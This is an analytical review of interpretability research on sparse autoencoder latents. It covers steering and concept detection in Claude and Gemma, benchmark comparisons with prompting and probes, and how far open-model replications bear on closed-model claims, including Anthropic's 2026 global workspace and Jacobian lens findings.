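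Gemma 3 would suit a proper test because it comes in five sizes and Google DeepMind has released transcoders for it. Researchers could run the same translated paragraphs through every size, using dictionaries with similar sparsity and several random seeds. They would also need to repeat the swaps at each size, because the same latents can be active in two languages without the model using them to reach its answer.

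## Using latents to steer a model and to detect concepts

Researchers can use a latent to detect a concept, by reading its value on a text, or to steer the model, by setting its value artificially and seeing how the output changes. The language-swap experiments in Haiku used steering to test an explanation of one computation. Templeton and colleagues had earlier used it on Claude 3 Sonnet to test the labels of individual latents, with striking results, but did not compare it with other ways of controlling a model. Researchers working on Gemma 2 have since made that comparison, and simpler methods have mostly performed better.

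### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value α on every token, whatever value the encoder gives it. They changed the latent, decoded the result, and added back the dictionary's reconstruction error. Everything then cancels except the change to that one latent:

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the latent's normal value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. In the four-dimensional example used earlier, latent 2 had a value of 2.5 and the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). If 2.5 were its maximum, clamping the latent to ten times that value would change x from (1, 4, 1, 1) to (1, 26.5, 1, 1), a vector about six times as long. A single latent usually makes up a smaller share of a real activation, but ten times its maximum is still far outside the model's normal range.

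When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure latent to five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration released the same week as the paper, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

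The code-error latent is a better test because the researchers moved it in both directions. They gave Sonnet a Python session with a correct function for adding two numbers. When they set the latent to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. They then misspelled a variable in the function as "rihgt" and clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum, a value the encoder can never produce. Sonnet output 3, which the correct code would have returned for 1 and 2. With an extra input marker at the end of the prompt, it rewrote the function without the typo, though this depended on the details of the prompt. Another latent, for functions that perform addition, led Sonnet to output 3 for a function multiplying 1 by 2.

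These experiments add evidence for the labels. The researchers labelled the latents from text that activates them, then intervened on text where they were inactive, and the effects still matched the labels. But the published cases don't include a success rate, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent and the other examples were hand-picked. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also objects that most of the time the Golden Gate latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Those activations are weak, and clamping the latent at ten times its maximum doesn't show what they do.

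Three claims are easy to confuse: that a latent can affect behaviour, that its effect matches its label, and that steering with latents works better than simpler methods. The Sonnet paper makes the first two, calling its results "compelling evidence" that its interpretations match how the model uses its features. It doesn't make the third, and it didn't compare latents with another method. The first claim is the easiest to satisfy, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow.

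### How AxBench compared the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with a dozen or so other methods on the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used Gemma Scope dictionaries at two layers of each model and took 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia's labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts used to train the supervised methods, with 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

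In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept. A language model gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. If the concept is baseball, a fluent reply that mentions baseball but ignores the instruction scores 0, even if its other two ratings are 2. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others.

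The detection task is to decide whether a text contains the concept. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the layers tested for the methods most relevant here.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
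| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all weights (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent chosen by its label | Uses no labelled examples | 0.165 | 0.695 |
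| Latent chosen with labelled examples | Takes the best detector | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Learns to separate the two sets of examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Classifies texts by their words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as latents on steering. Its lead was larger in the larger model, where it averaged 1.07, compared with 0.71 in the smaller one. Latents averaged about 0.17 in both. Prompting benefits because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference of means doesn't have this advantage, and Wu and colleagues add its direction to the activations just as they add a latent's. It still scored higher than latents, winning 59% of comparisons on individual concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

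AxBench adds a multiple of the latent's direction instead of clamping the latent. The two operations differ only on tokens where the latent is already active, because fᵢ is zero on all other tokens.

The results also show that a method that detects concepts well may still be poor at steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was among the worst at steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. The detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

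The comparison puts the latents at a disadvantage in one way: the supervised methods learned from texts written to match a label, so they could learn the labelled concept even if the label was wrong for the latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels favour concepts tied to particular tokens and often miss more abstract ones, and that this partly explains the poor scores. The comparison is realistic for someone who has only a published dictionary and its labels, but it doesn't separate the effects of bad labels from those of bad directions.

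### Choosing latents by what they do

What activates a latent may differ from what the latent does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed separate scores for the two roles. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. To get the output score, they push the latent up strongly after a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and calculate

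output score ≈ (1 − r/V) p

Here r is the rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, p is its probability, and V is the vocabulary size. The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without the push, but that quantity is usually negligible. If a listed token becomes the most likely one with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma had a high input score (0.82) but an output score near zero. It fires on "primary", but increasing its activation produced no coherent text related to that word, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". A layer-22 latent associated with "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing its activation to a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model only repeated "hair".

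In a random sample of latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. Arad and colleagues then filtered out latents with low output scores, and steering with the remaining ones produced their listed tokens more often. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether those tokens become more likely. Their AxBench experiment is a better test because a language model judges whether the reply contains the labelled concept. The table compares their results on Gemma 2 9B with figures from AxBench.

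| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents without a filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe compares their filtered latents with AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain was 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31, so most of the improvement over AxBench's figures at layer 31 was present before filtering.

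Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AxBench used an OpenAI model. The order of averaging may matter too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test replies. Suppose one fluent reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the reverse. Each scores 0 by AxBench's method. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and the rival methods' figures in the table don't benefit from it.

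The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the rival methods were tested on all 500. Filtering may still be useful, but it leaves the other concepts without a latent for steering. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for choosing latents by their effect than for the claim that filtered latents match supervised methods.

### Comparisons from 2026

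Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for latents whose firing predicted a tag. They scored the matches with an F1 adjusted to compare common and rare tags fairly, required an output score above 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. The dictionaries had 131,000 latents and came from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

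On several forums, the relabelled latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Latents with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the original result seems sound for those labels. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so in this experiment a well-supported label mattered more than a direct test of the latent's effect.

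Prompting still had the highest overall scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether replies included the concept, latents scored almost as well as prompting. Prompting's overall lead must therefore come mostly from fluency and following instructions, which fits their description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Their selection also favours latents that closely match a popular topic, such as baseball. Prompting, too, scored higher on these tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier targets. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts.

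The output score did worse in a later comparison on a smaller model. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside a two-sided filter in which a language model judges descriptions of both what activates a latent and what raising it does. Averaged over settings that keep more or fewer latents, the two-sided filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Unfiltered latents scored only 0.140, so an improvement of this size leaves them far below the 0.731 that AxBench reported for prompting at the same layer.

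Feature splitting may partly explain the weakness, because raising one of several split latents activates only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Other latents whose directions resembled a probe for the behaviour worked about as well, which suggests steering with a group of related latents.

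The open-model results leave little doubt that latents can affect behaviour. They weaken the claim that a latent's effect matches its label, which holds for many carefully chosen latents but not reliably for those with ordinary automatic labels. The effects of Sonnet's best examples could match their labels, but those examples don't show how many other latents do the same. Anthropic never claimed that latents steer better than simpler methods. In these benchmarks, latents did not steer better than prompting, and at best they roughly matched LoRA on favourable concepts.

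### Recognising harmful intent in new data

Unlike steering, detection doesn't require changing the model, so it might suit dictionaries better. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B could be used to identify prompts in which a user wants to do harm. They expected a classifier using only a few latents to generalise well, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe on the full activations.

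The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some harmful test prompts were disguised in ways absent from the training data. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something innocuous, such as synonyms for its key words. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this shifted data. A classifier using a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Classifiers using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on data like the training set but clearly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had expected.

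Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Some of the loss comes from the reconstruction itself. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations lost only 0.002 in AUROC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the shifted data. The dictionary must therefore discard information that helps the probe generalise.

The other causes are less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack the right latents. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents relevant ones, in which case limiting the number of latents wouldn't favour the relevant patterns. Smith and colleagues did not treat one failure as decisive, but the lack of clear successes elsewhere worried them.

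Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion across a wide variety of datasets. Latents beat ordinary probes on some of them, but with so many datasets, this could be luck. So the researchers tested whether adding latents to a set of ordinary methods improved the combined result, and found no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of them report that latents didn't consistently help even under difficult conditions. The post also describes promising results for latents that disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong competing method.

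### Finding what nobody has labelled

A dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs examples of a known concept. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, so only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training, which presumably improved the linear probe as well. The comparison with the probe therefore understates how much the dictionary contributed.

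Using latents to find flaws in a dataset doesn't require a dictionary for the model being probed, because the flaws are in the data. A researcher could use Gemma Scope to inspect a dataset before training a larger model's probe on it. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without a dictionary. Smith and colleagues describe one method, which is to train an ordinary probe and read the general web text that activates it most. A dictionary may still be more convenient, since it comes with labels for many possible patterns.

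*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists narrower successes from other groups, in which latents helped remove bias from a classifier, identify unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. In the last case, latents beat the other methods, including simpler ones, when labelled examples were scarce. But each study covered a single example, and Smith and colleagues point out that "is a regular expression" is the kind of simple concept a dictionary is likely to capture in one latent.

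More recently, researchers have used latents to describe text for statistical analysis. For example, testing whether polite complaints get faster replies requires comparing complaints that are otherwise similar, because polite complaints may also concern different topics. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to describe these other characteristics and match texts on them. In its simulations, selecting a relevant subset of latents kept more of the data and usually made the matched groups more alike. The exception was religion, where matching still reduced the standardised difference between the groups from 0.55 to around 0.2.

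## What an open-model result says about the closed model

Gemma latents with ordinary labels steer poorly, but nobody outside Anthropic can test whether Sonnet's ordinary latents steer any better. The same limit applies to every comparison between an open and a closed model. How much an open result should change anyone's view of Claude or GPT-4 depends on what the original report claimed and how closely the open experiment resembles the original.

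### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim is about one model, such as the claim that Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge latent that responds to text in six languages. A method claim is about the tool used to find latents, such as the claim that latents split as a dictionary grows. A quantity claim gives a number, such as the 65% of latents that were dead in Sonnet's widest dictionary. A general claim is about language models as a class, such as the claim that different models learn corresponding features.

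| Original claim | Kind | Open result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent becomes several in a wider dictionary | Method | Splitting in GPT-2 and Gemma, but with more absorption at larger widths | Held, though wider isn't simply finer |
| Reconstruction error falls smoothly with width | Method | Wider dictionaries do better in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama; the slope varies | Direction held |
| A concept gets its own latent once it is common enough | Method and quantity | No direct test | Untested |
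| 65% of latents are dead at a width of 34 million | Quantity | From 87% to under 1% on the same Llama activations | Depends on the training recipe |
| Newer dictionary types have more dense latents, which mostly look meaningless | Method | Gemma has them, and some track position, topic or confidence | Presence held; "meaningless" weakened |
| Latents are easier to interpret than neurons | Method | Higher scores for latents, but dictionaries of random models also score well | Held, with less significance |
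| Different models learn corresponding features | General | Average best correlation of 0.725 between two Pythia models, but TopK dictionaries of one model share only 42% of latents | Held for many latents, not for a fixed list |
| Many latents respond in several languages | Existence | In Gemma 3, overlap of 0.39 for translated paraphrases and 0.13 for unrelated text | Held, mainly for widely used languages |
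| Haiku computes with language-independent features | Existence | Six open models translate concepts averaged over several languages | Held for simple concepts |
| Larger models share more features between languages | General | No controlled comparison | Untested |
| Steering a latent has the effect its label suggests | Existence | Works for well-chosen Gemma latents, unreliable for ordinary labels | Held in weaker form |

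A failed replication in an open model weakens a general claim the most. A claim about all language models includes Gemma, so one clear counterexample there makes the claim false as stated. Its defenders can only narrow it, perhaps to models above a certain size. A failed replication weakens a claim about a method almost as much. If latents had not split in Gemma, Anthropic would have needed to specify which models its description of splitting applies to.

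Sonnet could have a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge even if Gemma had none, so not finding one in Gemma would be evidence against the claim about Sonnet only to the extent that the two models are alike. The same applies to claims about quantities, since numbers can be expected to differ between models. Experiments on open models are more useful for showing what a number depends on, as they did for dead latents.

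A clear result about an open model can leave the question unsettled for the closed one. Anthropic had reported that Claude can sometimes detect a concept that researchers inject into its activations. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, reports that Llama did so in 0 of 400 trials. If Llama's true success rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 2%, so the failure is clear for Llama and more trials would add little. But in the discussion under the post, the writer agreed with a commenter that only an experiment on Claude could be decisive.

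### Differences that could explain a failure

A replication on an open model can fail even if the original claim is true, because the two experiments differ in a way that affects the result. Seven such differences recur, and experiments on open models provide some evidence about each.

| Difference | Open evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|
| Model size | Overlap between languages follows the same general pattern in Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, but a four-layer model lacked the shared middle layers of deeper ones |
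| Chat training | Base-model dictionaries mostly carry over to chat-tuned models |
| Layer | Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents in its last two layers than in the middle |
| Width | Average sensitivity is 0.92 to 0.94 at 65K latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1 million |
| Dictionary type | On GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents were stable between seeds, compared with 50% to 62% for TopK |
| Training data | A mostly English dictionary recovered 92.6% of the loss on English and 81.2% on Chinese |
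| Measure | A latent that fires once per million tokens usually looks dead over 100,000 tokens but not over 10 million |

Chat training is an obvious candidate for explaining differences between the open and closed results, since Sonnet was chat-tuned and most open dictionaries come from base models. Templeton and colleagues mention in a footnote that their method also works on Sonnet's base model. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct the activations of the chat-tuned version. These did almost as well as dictionaries trained on the chat-tuned version itself. Zhengfu He and colleagues also tested their Llama dictionaries on a chat-tuned model, and the dictionaries transferred fairly well.

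Chat training therefore seems to leave most directions in place, so it is a weak explanation for a failed search for splitting or dead latents. But reconstruction averages over everything the model represents. Suppose chat training added a few directions for deciding whether to refuse a request, and these account for 2% of the variance. A base-model dictionary could miss them completely and lose only two percentage points of explained variance. Further training on chat data helped Smith and colleagues' latents detect harmful intent, so the difference between base and chat models does matter for some concepts.

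Differences in width and model size are harder to rule out. The open collections go up to about a million latents, and Anthropic hasn't said how large Sonnet is, so nobody outside the company can judge how far a result from a 9B or 27B model must be extrapolated to apply to Sonnet.

### How far a failure should lower belief

Bayes' rule makes the effect of these differences explicit. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader gives a claim about Claude a 70% chance of being true. An open test would succeed with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, since even a false claim about Claude can hold in another model or pass a weak test. After a failure, the reader's belief should be

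(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

Now suppose the open model is so unlike Claude that the test has only a 0.5 chance of succeeding even if the claim is true. The same failure gives

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.35 / 0.56 ≈ 0.63

The table adds a general claim, which should hold in almost any model if true. It also shows the effect of a successful replication in each case.

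| Case | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about Claude, similar open model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Claim about Claude, dissimilar open model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Claim about all language models | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Differences between the models can legitimately explain a failed replication. But if those differences make the open model less likely to show a feature that the closed model has, they also make a success weaker evidence about the closed model. A researcher who would have announced a success in GPT-2 as confirmation can't dismiss a failure there on the grounds that GPT-2 is too small.

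Tests count as separate pieces of evidence only if they could have gone wrong independently. Two independent failures to replicate in similar models would lower belief in the closed-model finding from 0.70 to 0.40 and then to 0.16. But many of the Gemma studies use the same Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all started from one random seed, so a flaw in those dictionaries would affect all of those studies. A second failure with the same dictionary may barely lower belief further.

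### What a success adds

A successful replication in an open model makes it more likely that the phenomenon isn't peculiar to one company's model or code. It also shows that outsiders can use the method to find the phenomenon. However, it provides little evidence about any particular latent in the closed model.

Finding a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Gemma is only weak evidence that Anthropic labelled Sonnet's correctly, because whether Gemma has one hardly depends on whether that label is right. For example, if the chance of finding one in Gemma is 0.80 when Anthropic's label is right and 0.75 when it is wrong, finding one raises the probability that the label is right only from 0.70 to 0.71.

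A second dictionary trained on an exact copy of Sonnet might still lack a matching latent, because it could divide the same concepts differently. Evidence for the original latent's label has to come from Sonnet itself, as it did in Templeton and colleagues' multilingual and steering tests.

### Whether to trust the original reports

Readers who can't check a claim have to decide how far to trust the people who made it, and here there are good reasons to trust them. Templeton and colleagues state in their abstract that their set of features is incomplete and that they can't rigorously test whether the features capture what Sonnet computes. They also say which latents they picked for being easy to interpret. OpenAI's public GPT-2 dictionaries would have let others catch a mistake in the method.

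Anthropic has also revised its view of dense features and its method for training dictionaries. When outsiders could look for a reported phenomenon in open models, they have mostly found it. This should raise confidence in the original teams' other claims, which nobody else can check.

There are also specific reasons for doubt. The most memorable Sonnet results are selected examples without a success rate, and "many" multilingual latents could mean almost any share of the dictionary. The paper also doesn't compare its results with steering by a plain instruction or with a model with random weights, two baselines that changed how findings in open models were interpreted. It omits Sonnet's size and the units on some plots, so even a researcher with a similar model couldn't tell whether its scaling curve matched Sonnet's.

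These omissions do little to weaken claims that something exists. One thoroughly tested latent is enough to show that Sonnet contains a latent of that sort, even if the researchers went looking for a good example. The omissions are a serious problem for claims about many or most latents, or about models in general. The chosen examples provide almost no evidence for those claims, and the open-model results, despite their differences, are usually the best evidence available.

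### A recent claim: the global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, makes a much broader claim than findings about individual latents. It reports that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can put into words, hold in mind and reason with, while most of their processing does not use these representations. This resembles global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people gain conscious access to information when it enters a shared workspace and becomes available to many brain processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

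Their method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ leads to changes in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and about a thousand prompts:

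J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ)

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by the matrix J, then applies the model's usual word-scoring step to produce a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged.

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency from the way a concept is used in one particular sentence. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one context and by 1 in another, but raises the score of "web" by 3 in the first and lowers it by 3 in the second. The averages are 1.5 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "spider".

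To test whether Claude uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Over 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

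The researchers also tested whether the lens directions affect the answer more than the rest of a concept's representation does. For a larger set of 90 prompts, they built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

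Some abilities didn't depend on the lens directions. After a Spanish passage, swapping the Spanish direction for the French one made the model name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

The paper makes all four kinds of claim. It makes an existence claim (Claude has such a set of representations), quantitative claims (the 54% and 70% figures), and a method claim (the Jacobian lens reads hidden steps better than the logit lens). Its title makes a general claim because it refers to language models rather than to Claude, so failures to replicate in open models should count heavily against that claim.

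### Tests on Qwen

Anthropic sent advance drafts to outside experts and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda's response includes a test he ran with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Experiment | Result in Claude | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
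|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model has picked from a category | New item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
| Hold a concept in mind while copying text | Concept appeared in the lens, more often in larger models | Moderate success |
| Compare the lens directions across layers | Three blocks of layers | Similar blocks, but four or five and less clean |
| Swap a concept on prompts in other languages | English word directions changed a Chinese answer | Replicated |
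| Swap a hidden intermediate fact | 54% to 70% success | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Swapping the rhyme changed earlier words | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Intermediate results appeared in the right order | Failed |

Nanda's conclusion that the core claims replicate is generous. The hidden-fact experiment is among the best evidence that Claude reasons with these representations, but its result in Qwen has a simpler explanation. The direction for Paris might be close to the direction for France plus one for "capital city". Swapping France for China would then change the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation in Sonnet and found that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked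 better throughout.

Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic came from a weaker model or from mistakes in the experiment. In the invented example, this amounts to lowering the chance of success from 0.8 towards 0.5. The smaller sample probably didn't cause the failures. His team averaged over only 25 prompts, but Anthropic found that ten work almost as well as a thousand.

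A second group, Wang and Reid (2026), used the same Qwen model as a baseline in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a study of two models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core, 16 times in these tests. Wang and Reid ran eleven families of intervention experiments and report workspace-like representations in both looped models.

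One result from Claude didn't carry over to Huginn. In most trials, Sonnet named a concept that researchers had injected into its activations, but Huginn did so in 0 of 97. Yet when Wang and Reid redirected concepts that Huginn had computed itself, its answer changed to match in 98% of cases. Size can't explain the failure, because Ouro is smaller than Huginn and does name injected concepts. Wang and Reid suggest that the cause is training, since Ouro's developers trained it to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, while Huginn's trained only the final output. A model can therefore have the rest of the workspace without being able to report an injected concept.

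Wang and Reid also warn that results can depend on the measure used. Two of their results from a simple list of the lens's top eight words disappeared when they instead used the sparse decomposition that Anthropic uses. In another case, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

The division into layers seems to vary between models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) examined open models that handle both images and text, and in Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 it found a separation resembling the one Anthropic reported. The change at the start of the supposed workspace was sharper in those two models than in Gemma 3.

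### Tests of the lens itself

Outsiders can check the Jacobian lens method more easily than they could check Sonnet's dictionaries. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that by 10 July Neuronpedia offered Jacobian lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

The clearest failed replication is on GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the word GPT-2 was about to produce. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the one layer where the Jacobian lens did better, both lenses ranked the word around 220th. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help.

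Much of this result is based on next-word prediction, a different measure from Anthropic's. The Jacobian lens is meant to show concepts the model is using, whether or not it is about to say them, and in Claude it also predicted the next word badly until the last few layers. The post's other test is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on words one to five places further on, where averaging over later positions ought to help. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and earlier research had found the logit lens unusually effective on it, so the failure is better evidence that the method doesn't work on every model than that the results for Claude are wrong.

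On the larger open model Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens had a small advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the model represented a word internally but did not output it. In the layers that correspond to the workspace, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. According to the study, the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them.

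Getting a model to output a word by steering along the word's lens direction is weak evidence for a workspace. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows mathematically that, averaged over contexts, a small push along a word's lens direction raises that word's score faster than an equal push in any other direction. The lens's definition therefore implies that this steering would lead the model to output the word, whether or not the model has a workspace.

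The same circularity affects the larger claim about a global workspace. A method that selects directions with strong, consistent effects across contexts may find representations that many parts of the model can use, whether or not they form a distinct system. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose influence on later states is large and coherent, and tests the theory on a toy transformer. Ostrow argues that this bias explains earlier results with the lens, but takes no position on the global workspace.

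Anthropic's comparison of the lens part of a concept with the remainder best answers this objection, because the remainder carried most of the variance but had little effect of its own. None of the open-model tests described here repeats that comparison and reports success rates, so the evidence for a separate workspace still comes mainly from Claude. The open-model tests give good support to a more modest general claim, that some language models keep intermediate concepts in a form close to the words for them.
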